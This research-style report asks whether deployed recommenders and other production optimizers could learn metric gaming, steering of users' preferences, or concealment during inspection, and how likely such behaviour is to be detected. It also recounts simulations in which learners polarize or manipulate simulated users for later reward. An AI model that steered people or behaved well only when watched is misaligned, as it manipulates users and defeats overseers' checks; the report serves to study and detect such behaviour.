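# Would strategic misbehavior by production machine-learning systems have been detected?

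## Systems trained on business metrics, and the dispute over what they learned

A production optimizer is a machine-learning system in live commercial or industrial use whose operator tunes its decisions to raise a measured outcome. That outcome, the business metric, might be hours of video watched, sales per advertising dollar, or kilowatt-hours saved. Such systems date back to at least the late 1990s, when Amazon ran the first widely known online recommendation algorithm, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The large social media platforms followed in the 2010s.

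AI safety researchers have long worried that a system continually optimized to raise a metric will do so in ways its owners would reject, such as cheating, manipulating people or hiding what it does. Companies have optimized production systems this way for years. Few public reports describe one that learned to do any of these things, and people draw opposite conclusions from that.

### Three systems and the terms they need

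When a viewer opens a video site, a recommender narrows the catalog to a few hundred candidates, predicts how the viewer would respond to each, and puts those with the highest predictions at the top. According to Narayanan, nearly all such predictions are based on how similar users engaged with similar items. The definition of engagement varies, and on YouTube it has mainly meant expected watch time since 2012.

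An ad bidder works on another part of the same screen. As the page loads, an exchange offers the empty ad slot to advertisers' programs, and each has a fraction of a second to bid. If a bidder estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will buy, and a sale is worth $40, the slot is worth four cents. Whether a sale follows feeds into the next estimate.

The third example is a controller for chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that DeepMind and Google built with Trane, a maker of building systems. Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 sensor values and chooses settings for 12 controls, including target temperatures and on-off switches. It samples 100,000 permitted combinations, discards those it predicts would break a comfort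 or safety limit, and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

The chiller plant is the cleanest place to fix some terms. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise, here the negative of the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step. The *horizon* is how far ahead the outcomes counted in the reward reach. In standard notation, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

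$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the system myopic. Luo and colleagues left later rewards unshrunk and cut the sum off at a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

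Engineers train production optimizers in two main ways. In supervised prediction, the system learns from logged examples to predict a label, such as how many minutes a viewer will watch a video. The usual theory assumes that these predictions do not affect later examples. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The system's actions change the inputs it receives next, and training credits those actions for later rewards.

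In practice, the line between reinforcement learning and predictive control blurs. Luo's controller uses neural networks to predict energy use over the look-ahead period and a rule to pick a good prediction. Its builders call this reinforcement learning and describe the algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centers. Yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count those data centers as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. So outsiders can disagree even about what kind of learning a well-known system uses. For the question of learned strategy, the label matters less than whether training credits an action for its later consequences.

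Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change helps. In these live experiments, they assign users or time periods to two versions, at random or by alternation, and compare averages. A single building doesn't have enough users to split, so Luo and colleagues alternated control of the plant daily between the learned controller and the older rule-based program, which kept the weather roughly comparable. The learned controller cut energy use by about 9 percent at a university and about 13 percent at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Some companies also measure longer-term effects with a *holdout*, a group of users kept off the system, often for months.

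### What would count as strategic misbehavior

Strategic misbehavior is behavior that the operator would reject, but that a system learned because it raises the measured objective by affecting people, rivals, data or overseers. It comes in three grades, which differ in how much planning they need and how hard they are to detect. None requires consciousness, or intention in the everyday sense.

*Metric gaming* means raising a metric in a way nobody intended. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes how a developer of the discussion site LessWrong ran into it while building a recommendation feature. The system kept favoring the most clickbaity posts, which served the stated objective but not the developer's actual one. The developer imposed quotas by age, with half of all recommendations going to posts more than a year old, and accepted a lower click-through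 rate. Narayanan explains the web's ads for earwax and toenail fungus cures in much the same way. Clicks on ads are so rare that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the ad engine counts it as a success, and it records nothing about the people who are repulsed. A myopic predictor will do this without any planning, and anyone can see the results on the screen.

*Steering* means changing users, rivals or data so that later reward is easier to get. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers the second a form of cheating in many settings, including news. A bidder might steer its rivals by holding prices up until they move their budgets elsewhere, then buying cheaply. Each decision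 in such a sequence can look ordinary, so the pattern can be seen only over time and by comparison with people or markets that the system left alone.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that arguments about steering tend to conflate. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it. A myopic learner can leave a present incentive hidden, but this protection is fragile. In their simplest test, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the right guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that ran several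 learners side by side and periodically overwrote the worst fifth with copies of the best, learners failed the test at high rates by making the higher guess, although nobody had changed the score.

A company that tries many tweaks and keeps the ones that win an A/B test is also running an outer loop, although a slow one with people in it. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that "our model just predicts clicks" does not fully answer the worry about steering, because the selection among models may have a longer horizon than any single model does.

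*Concealment* means behaving differently when observed. Suppose a pricing program gets requests from both shoppers and a regulator's test accounts, and something in its inputs distinguishes the two. If high quotes to the test accounts have tended to be followed by forced price cuts, training could favor low quotes for those accounts alone. The program would only need to learn a correlation to do this. Anticipating a kind of inspection that never occurred in training would take much more, something close to planning around a model of the overseer. Concealment is the hardest grade to detect because the system behaves well during the inspection itself.

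### Russell's claim and the replies

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that algorithms are already steering people on a very large scale. He wrote that content-selection algorithms on social media typically maximize click-through, and that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like to click on. He argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms learn to make users more extreme, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Later, in his Reith Lectures for the BBC, he said the algorithms were better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in, as Computing's *Social media* reported.

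The passage makes a decent case that the incentive exists, but a much weaker one that deployed systems could have learned from it, or did. Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, raised this point on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. Making a person more predictable is hard, he argued, so noise should obscure the gain from doing it, as should the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. If a site introduces someone to a new channel and the person then watches its other videos, the site has made that person more predictable without changing what the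 person wants.

The argument from noise is weaker than it looks, because an effect too small to find in one person's record could still be statistically visible across many users. Suppose, for illustration, that a run of recommendations shifts someone's tastes a little and raises the chance of a click from 5 percent to 5.1 percent. Over the next thousand recommendations that is one extra click, while chance alone moves the person's total by about seven in either direction. But between two groups of a million people each, the same difference would be about a hundred standard errors from zero if chance were the only source of variation. Real users differ from each other far more than that, which reduces the margin, but a large platform has enough users to compensate. Narayanan similarly observes that on most platforms users engage with less than 1 percent of what the algorithm recommends, yet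 the algorithms are accurate in the aggregate. Freitas-Groff's doubt still applies to whether anything in the training process makes the comparison and credits the later click to the earlier recommendation.

His point about the larger gain from present tastes also holds, except that when two videos have nearly equal immediate appeal, a small later payoff could still decide between them if training counts it.

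A commenter in the same thread, reallyeli, offered a simpler account, in which people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks feeds it to them. If they grow more extreme as a result, that is a by-product. Freitas-Groff said he leaned toward this explanation too. Another commenter, SamClarke, objected that the algorithm's intentions don't matter, only which behavior minimizes the training loss. Reallyeli's reply, probably the most useful comment in the discussion, was to drop the word "intention" and ask whether training would have selected the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would have, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway. If that guess is right, the recommender is gaming the metric, perhaps with awful results, and Russell is wrong about the mechanism.

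reallyeli sketched an experiment in which the algorithm would choose between an item that people are likely to click and one that fewer people click but that polarizes those who do. If it consistently chose the polarizing item, the choice would be hard to explain by immediate clicks. Freitas-Groff had proposed exposing one group to a recommender, keeping another group off it, and then checking in a common environment whether the exposed group had become more predictable. That would measure how people changed, but it could not show why the system had learned to change them. Researchers have since studied the question in simulations, including a Berkeley-led team with Russell among its members, whose work was publicized by CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Simulations show what a recommender could learn, but the forum dispute was about what deployed ones had learned.

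Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, criticized popular arguments that recommender systems cause harm. In a post urging effective altruists to work on these systems, Vendrov and Nixon had blamed them for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah checked their links and found two news articles, a study of what users *believe* about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper about phones whose findings could just as well be explained by email. Vendrov conceded, and since October 2021 the post has carried a note calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". Shah also criticized Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology companies. When an interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has bad outcomes without a recommender, Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, but seemed to treat this as support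 for his argument rather than a problem for it.

Shah said he was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders are harmful and wanted data. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) likewise describes the evidence for those phenomena as mixed. These assessments concern harm to society, however, not whether the systems learned to behave strategically. A system could steer its users toward a predictable taste in cooking videos, for example, without polarizing anyone, and polarization could also rise for reasons other than steering.

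Testimony from inside the industry supports both sides of the dispute. An engineer who had worked on music recommendations at a technology giant has written that such systems are "very much not black boxes to the people building them". In this account, many hand-crafted signals went into a small neural network, which predicted several kinds of engagement, and a formula written by data scientists combined the predictions. The teams A/B tested every tweak at huge scale, and a gain of half a percent on a secondary metric counted as a major win. A design like that leaves little room for a hidden plan inside the network. But the engineer found the social side effects of maximizing engagement hard to predict. Any steering of users would be among those side effects. The company also maximized account retention rather than total engagement, which the engineer presented as a sign of responsibility.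 It may well have been one, but retention is still a long-horizon metric, and selecting tweaks by it rewards whatever keeps people coming back, including changes in the people themselves. This is one person's recollection of one company, and the engineer declined to vouch for others.

Shah also argued that recommenders differ from the systems that alignment researchers worry about because those systems would act deliberately and make plans in unfamiliar situations, while recommenders do neither. Ivan Vendrov replied that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, "a small, but increasing fraction" of the total, can carry out complex and novel sequences of actions toward an objective, and that they constantly encounter new situations because the world changes. Shah asked how he knew this, and said that most reinforcement learning is better described as repeating what worked well in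 the past, with possible exceptions only among the very largest projects, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero.

Shah may be right about that, but it would not rule out metric gaming, which requires only repeating what worked. Steering could also be learned this way, provided that some recommendations happened to shift users in a profitable direction and that training credited the later reward to them. Only the more elaborate forms of concealment require novel planning. The exchange leaves open the factual questions of how many deployed systems have a horizon long enough to learn from their own effects, and what those systems did with it.

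Nobody in these discussions produced a confirmed case of a deployed recommender that learned to steer its users, or a proper investigation that found nothing. Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company examined the effects of its own algorithms. How strongly the lack of confirmed cases favors the skeptics depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that strategic misbehavior, if it occurred, would have led to a public report.

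## How much a lack of reports can show

A lack of reports that a system misbehaved is some evidence that it didn't, unless nobody could have found out. A short probability calculation gives the strength of that evidence for a given probability of detection.

### The rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a system misbehaved, as judged before anyone checks for reports, and let $d$ be the detection probability. If the system misbehaved, the chance of hearing nothing is $1-d$. If it did not, hearing nothing is certain, as long as nobody makes false reports. Silence can therefore come about in two ways, which together have probability $p(1-d)+(1-p)$, or $1-pd$. Bayes' rule divides the part that involves misbehavior by the total:

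$$P(\text{misbehaved}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The rule is easier to use with odds. A lack of reports multiplies the odds of misbehavior by $1-d$, whatever they were before. With $d=0.9$ the odds fall to a tenth of their earlier value, and with $d=0.02$ they fall by only 2%. Whenever $d$ is above zero, the probability of misbehavior falls at least a little.

The simpler formula gives a lack of reports slightly too much weight because it ignores false reports. If a well-behaved system has probability $f$ of being falsely reported, the multiplier becomes $(1-d)/(1-f)$, which is closer to 1 as long as $f$ is smaller than $d$. If false reports about well-behaved systems were as likely as true reports about misbehaving ones, a lack of reports would not be evidence either way.

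The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" in a 2009 article. He measured the strength of evidence by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under two hypotheses. Here that ratio is $1-d$ to 1. His central example is the fossil record. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be evidence against shared ancestry. But fossils form so rarely that this evidence may be extremely weak. He also discussed fishing, where a net with wide holes brings up no small fish whether or not the lake has any. This corresponds to $d=0$, the only case in which the slogan is strictly true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted on Econlib, writes that an absence can be strong or very weak evidence, "depending on how likely the cause is to produce the observation".

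This measure of evidence doesn't depend on $p$, which helps with the dispute over recommenders. Someone who shares Russell's suspicions and someone who shares Freitas-Groff's doubts will start from different values of $p$, and a lack of reports alone won't resolve their disagreement. They can still agree on $d$, and if they do, they should cut their odds by the same factor.

### Five steps from conduct to report

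A system's misbehavior becomes publicly known only if five things happen. Take a recommender that has learned to narrow its viewers' tastes to cooking videos. First, the company has to *record* what the system showed, to whom, and what those people watched months later. Someone then has to *examine* the records in a way that could expose the pattern, for instance by comparing these viewers with a holdout group. That person has to *recognize* the narrowing as a problem, although it could easily look like viewers discovering what they like. They have to *attribute* it to what the system learned, after ruling out a change in the catalog or a manager's decision to promote cooking videos. Finally, someone has to make it *public*, although the company might prefer to fix it quietly.

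People with no formal duty to look for misconduct are often the ones who expose it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors or the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Access to information and the prospect of a monetary reward each made a person significantly more likely to blow the whistle. Few people outside a company have this kind of access to its recommender system, while its engineers do.

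The detection probability is the product of the five probabilities, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. The following numbers are invented, purely to show how the multiplication behaves. Suppose the chance is 0.8 that the company recorded the traces, 0.5 that someone examined them, 0.4 that the examiner recognized a problem, 0.3 that they attributed it correctly, and 0.5 that anyone made it public. Then

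$$d = 0.8\times0.5\times0.4\times0.3\times0.5=0.024$$

None of the five values looks especially pessimistic, yet the public would hear of only about one case in forty. A lack of reports therefore lowers the probability of misbehavior only from $p=20$ percent to 19.6 percent. With $d=0.9$, it would fall to 2.4 percent, but reaching 0.9 through five equally reliable steps would require each to succeed about 98 percent of the time. Fixing one weak step would still leave $d$ far below 0.9. If attribution in the example were certain, $d$ would be only 0.08.

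The chain understates the chance of a report in one respect, because a case usually has more than one chance to come out. A departing employee might reveal what a regulator missed, and a team that overlooks a pattern this year could find it next year. If the example's 2.4 percent were the chance of a report each year, and the years were independent, the chance of a report within ten years would be about 22 percent. That is still low, and assuming independence overstates it, because if the company's standard test cannot detect a slow change in taste, running it ten times will not help.

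### A hundred silent systems

People who find the lack of reports reassuring usually have many systems in mind. Suppose there are 100 independent systems, each with a $p$ of 20 percent. The probability of no reports about any of them is $(1-pd)^{100}$. With $d=0.9$ this is about two in a billion, so if there were no reports, at least one assumption would have to be wrong, and $p$ would most likely be far below 20 percent. With $d=0.024$ the probability is about 62 percent, so a total lack of reports would be the expected result. Even then, if *all* 100 systems had misbehaved, there would be a 9 percent chance of no reports.

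The first of those results depends heavily on the assumption that companies are independent of each other, which is probably false. Companies may hire from the same pool of engineers, judge changes with the same kind of short A/B test, and face the same gaps in the law. If so, a blind spot at one company is likely to exist at most of the others.

An extreme case shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the standard tests can reveal steering. If they can, $d$ is 0.9 for every system, and if they cannot, it is zero for every system, so the average $d$ is 0.45. If detection were independent across systems with that average $d$, the chance of no reports at all would be less than one in ten thousand. With the shared blind spot, it is 50 percent. An observer who sees no reports should be almost certain that the tests cannot reveal steering, and should leave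 the probability that any given system misbehaved at 20 percent.

The detection probability also varies with the kind of misbehavior and is lowest for conduct that avoids notice. The LessWrong developer could see the clickbait, but would probably not have seen a slow shift in readers' tastes. Operators remove the misbehavior they notice, so what remains in a mature system will tend to be hard to see.

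If the 20 percent consists of a 10 percent chance of conspicuous misbehavior, with $d=0.9$, and a 10 percent chance of quiet misbehavior, with $d=0.024$, then a lack of reports lowers the first to about 1 percent and raises the second slightly, to nearly 11 percent. The chance of quiet misbehavior rises because the lack of reports is strong evidence against the conspicuous kind and very weak evidence against the quiet kind. A lack of reports about crude cheating can therefore be reassuring about that behavior while showing almost nothing about steering or concealment.

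### How other fields estimate what they miss

The invented numbers could be far off in either direction. Researchers in other fields have estimated real detection rates for conduct or harm that mostly stays hidden. For corporate fraud, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares companies that came under sudden extra scrutiny with companies that did not. For cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide a market, *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) looks at how often the authorities caught the same firms again. For harmful reactions to medicines, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) pools studies in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system.

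| Field | Source | Share that came to light | What the share refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate fraud | Dyck and colleagues | About 33 percent (95 percent interval 24 to 45) | Alleged frauds at large US public companies |
| Cartels | Ormosi | Under 20 percent a year in all but three years | Firms the European Commission had caught at least once |
| Drug reactions | *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* | Median 6 percent | Individual reactions, across 37 studies in 12 countries |

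If the fraud figure applied to a production optimizer, a lack of reports would lower a 20 percent estimated probability of strategic misbehavior to about 14 percent. The figure for drug reactions would lower it to 19 percent. Whether either figure applies to production optimizers depends on how the researchers arrived at it.

The fraud estimate relies on an unplanned event, the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001 the firm audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, whose accounting fraud came out that autumn and ruined both companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the books carefully. Journalists also searched these clients for other scandals, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dyck and colleagues counted the frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came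 to light by the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.

They then assumed that both groups had committed fraud equally often and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. If both assumptions hold, the ordinary chance of detection is the rate of exposed fraud in the ordinary group divided by the rate in the scrutinized group. The result ranged from 29 percent to 52 percent depending on the definition of fraud, with the low figure for cases that auditors uncovered and the high one for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases. The figure in the table combines the auditors' cases with corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were most likely to catch those.

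Errors in the two assumptions would bias the estimate in opposite directions. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than a third, which is why the researchers call their figure an upper bound. If Andersen's clients were already more fraudulent than other companies, the true rate would be higher. But on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. That check is convincing for accounting corrections, with 450 cases, but less so for securities lawsuits, where the ratio was still 0.63 and there were only 53 cases. All of the lawsuits were settled, so no court established intent.

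Cartel researchers have had no comparable accident to exploit, but they can estimate detection rates from the lifespans of discovered cartels, a method Bryant and Eckard introduced in 1991. If most of these cartels were short-lived, detection was probably quick. Bryant and Eckard estimated that a cartel in the United States had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of being detected in a given year. Combe, Monnier and Legal applied the method to European cases in *Cartels* and got about 13 percent. However, the data include only cartels that were discovered. Harrington and Wei warn in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* that these may not be representative, which would bias the estimates.

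Ormosi borrowed a technique that ecologists use to count animals. In its simplest form, a biologist marks 100 fish from a lake, puts them back, and later catches 80 fish, 20 of them marked. A fifth of the marked fish were caught again, so the second catch probably took a fifth of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400. Ormosi treated firms as the fish and each year of enforcement by the European Commission as a new catch. His data covered 492 firms caught between 1984 and 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders. Unlike the simple version, his model allowed firms to enter and leave the population and the chance of capture to change from year to year.

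A firm that the authorities caught only once may have gone out of business, stopped colluding, or become better at hiding its collusion. The method cannot distinguish these cases and counts them all as departures. Ormosi estimates that only 29 percent of firms were still catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88 percent in other years. Some of the other 71 percent presumably reformed, but any that learned to evade detection also dropped out of the calculation. Partly for this reason, he regards his figures as upper bounds for cartels in general. Anyone who judged concealment by production optimizers from known cases would face the same problem. Cartel detections also violate independence in the way described above, because one raid can expose several cartels. Ormosi tested for this and widened his margins of error.

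His percentages are yearly, so they don't compare directly with the fraud figure. A steady 15 percent chance of detection each year would add up to 80 percent over ten years. Cartels can leave documents and witnesses that survive until someone looks, so such accumulation is at least plausible. But a company that retrains a recommender every day and deletes old versions may destroy the evidence before anyone can examine it. Davies and Ormosi avoided the timing problem by estimating harm instead. On their cautious assumptions, undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

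Finland provides evidence about $p$, which the other cartel studies mostly leave open. Cartels were legal there until 1992, and more than 900 registered voluntarily, according to the American Economic Association. Many others did not register, so *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) uses a statistical model that allows for not knowing whether an industry had a cartel in a given year. It concludes that by 1990 almost all manufacturing industries had one. Conduct can therefore become the norm where the incentive is strong and nobody punishes it. This is a reason not to set $p$ very low just because misbehavior sounds exotic, but it is not a strong one for machine learning. Managers can see an incentive and act on it, while a learner may not pursue the same incentive, as some did not in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

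The drug studies use the most direct design. Researchers monitor a group of patients closely, record every suspected reaction, and check which ones doctors reported through the normal channels. In the middle half of the studies, between 82 and 98 percent of reactions went unreported. Most serious reactions also went unreported. In general practice, the median unreported share was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones, but in hospital studies it was 95 percent even for serious reactions. In studies of particular drugs known to cause particular serious reactions, it was 85 percent. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite their own earlier review, which linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. So even a trained observer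 who sees the patient can fail to complete the later steps.

The chance of discovering a dangerous drug can be much higher than 6 percent, because many patients may have the same reaction. If 100 patients have it and doctors report each case independently with probability 0.06, the chance of at least one report is 99.8 percent. Similarly, a recommender with a hundred million users repeats its conduct a hundred million times, which is a good argument that misbehavior would have come out if a single user could recognize it. The argument is much weaker for steering. A viewer whose tastes have narrowed has nothing unusual to report, so having more such viewers does not make a complaint more likely. The pattern appears only in a comparison between groups, which one team at the company may be able to make.

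None of these estimates can simply be repeated for steering or concealment by production optimizers. Dyck and colleagues estimate total fraud by dividing the number of exposed frauds by the detection rate, which they can estimate only if there are exposed frauds in both groups. Ormosi's method needs firms that the authorities caught more than once. With no confirmed cases, neither method can produce an estimate. Incident databases don't help because they collect public reports, so they contain only cases that have already passed all five steps. Only the drug researchers' approach could transfer, because it starts with a close look at a sample and doesn't depend on earlier reports.

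### Whether a low detection probability makes the claim untestable

A skeptic could object that this reasoning can be used to defend any accusation. Someone who believes that recommenders manipulate people can explain any lack of evidence by assuming a smaller $d$, so nothing could count against the belief.

The objection to assuming a low $d$ is fair. But the assumption supports belief in misbehavior less than it seems to. Even setting $d$ to zero only leaves the probability of misbehavior at $p$, so the case for suspicion has to come from somewhere else, such as the incentives or simulations of what a system would learn. A skeptic who finds the lack of reports reassuring relies on a high $d$, and must justify that assumption too.

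Such an argument has to concern a particular system and a particular kind of misbehavior. Most of it depends on ordinary facts, such as how long the company keeps its logs, whether it has ever held a group of users off the system and for how many months, and whether anybody looked at what those users watched or only at how much. A company could measure some of the steps by planting a fault. For example, it could give a small group of test accounts a policy built to narrow their recommendations, without telling the monitoring team, and see whether the team notices. If the team misses nine planted faults out of ten, its failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Someone who doesn't know these facts should use a range for $d$ rather than a convenient number. If $p$ is 20 percent and $d$ is between 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of misbehavior given no reports is between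 about 11 and 18 percent.

If misbehavior has gone undetected, more cases should appear when scrutiny increases. In the Andersen episode, cases appeared at roughly three times the ordinary rate on the measures the researchers trusted most. If a fifth of production optimizers misbehaved, and inspectors examined 30 of them at random with a 90 percent chance of catching each case, they would find nothing only about once in 400 tries. Finding nothing in those 30 inspections would be far stronger evidence of good behavior than decades without reports about a hundred systems that nobody had examined. The inspectors would need to justify the 90 percent figure, especially for systems that behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. To guard against that, they would have to collect at least some of their data in conditions the system could not distinguish from normal use.

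## What a recommender could learn to do to its users

Most of the evidence that a recommender could learn to steer its users comes from simulations. In every simulation described below, the researchers programmed the simulated users so that recommendations would influence them. The results therefore show which training methods lead a recommender to find and use such influence when it exists, but not whether a recommender can steer real users, or how far.

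### Two tests for a learner that changes its own task

Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system's behavior causes in its own inputs. In a recommender, the mix of people on the site can change as some leave, or the same people can come to want different things. Such shifts aren't necessarily bad. A program that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by making collisions rarer, as its makers hoped.

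An incentive to cause such a shift can be present but hidden from the learner, or revealed to it but not pursued. In a realistic system it's hard to tell which, because a learner that ignores an incentive may just lack the data or capacity to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore wrote two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue the incentive whenever it is revealed.

One is the number-guessing task from the start of this report, in which a high guess for one number makes the other easier to predict. The number that becomes easier has variance $\sigma^2$, and the other has variance 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of $\sigma^2+1$ per round. A high guess, just above 0.5, adds about 0.25 to the current round's error and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next round's, so it lowers the total error over time if $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.25. Ordinary training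 doesn't learn to guess high, because it adjusts each guess using only the current round's error, which always pulls the guess back toward zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here a program plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
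|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. With the discount $\gamma$ defined earlier, cooperating is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above one half. The test uses a $\gamma$ of zero, so a myopic learner should always defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it gives up reward now to improve conditions later.

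Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests, but many failed once the researchers added the outer loop described earlier, a method called population-based training. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. The outer loop's longer horizon explains part of this, but learners also failed when selection took place after every round, which gave both loops the same horizon. The researchers suggest that selection was picking up a correlation. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation.

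The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. A program that mostly repeats its moves will mostly see 0 after cooperating and −1/2 after defecting, even though defecting is better in both rows of the table. With $\gamma$ at zero, Q-learning still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when it was given a memory of a bad defection and the game started from a cooperative state. Without that setup, it always learned to defect. Setting $\gamma$ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often non-myopic behavior would occur in practice.

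Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward in one copy, it has moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so the benefit goes to a competing learner. Swapping reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both tests, although some small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. A company that reshuffles its users between experiments may get a little of this protection by accident.

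Their simulated news recommender had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a type of user an article at the top of the page raised that type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop selected them for accuracy. With the outer loop, they became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The remedy, context swapping, made no clear difference to these shifts. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the copies come to differ, so what works for one copy's audience may not work for another's.

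The outer loop increased the shift among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones. The overall pattern also depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests did. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that influence on users exists in this environment "by construction". They claim only that the outer loop can make a learner exploit that influence more.

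### Polarizing users early to please them later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied a learner closer to the ones Russell had in mind. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions in order to get more engagement in the long run.

They begin with a diagram of causes. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, yet Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a variable for what users care about, $\theta$, which the system never observes. Recommendations can change $\theta$, which opens this path to later reward:

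$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}$$

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by using one recommendation, $A_t$, to influence the click record after the next one, $S_{t+2}$, and so the reward for that next one, $R_{t+1}$. They say the system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. This is a precise version of the question reallyeli raised on the Effective Altruism Forum. One way to approximate the comparison would be to retrain the system without future reward.

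Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns one point. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing items and 10 percent for each of the others. Whenever users with a political leaning see an item from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's items by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping that chance at 75 percent. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarized, and they describe it as a great simplification.

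They trained a Q-learner on five such users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning, mostly by showing left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing items, which they had come to like more. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It showed centrist items to the centrist user, whose tastes no recommendation could change. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not in the training set.

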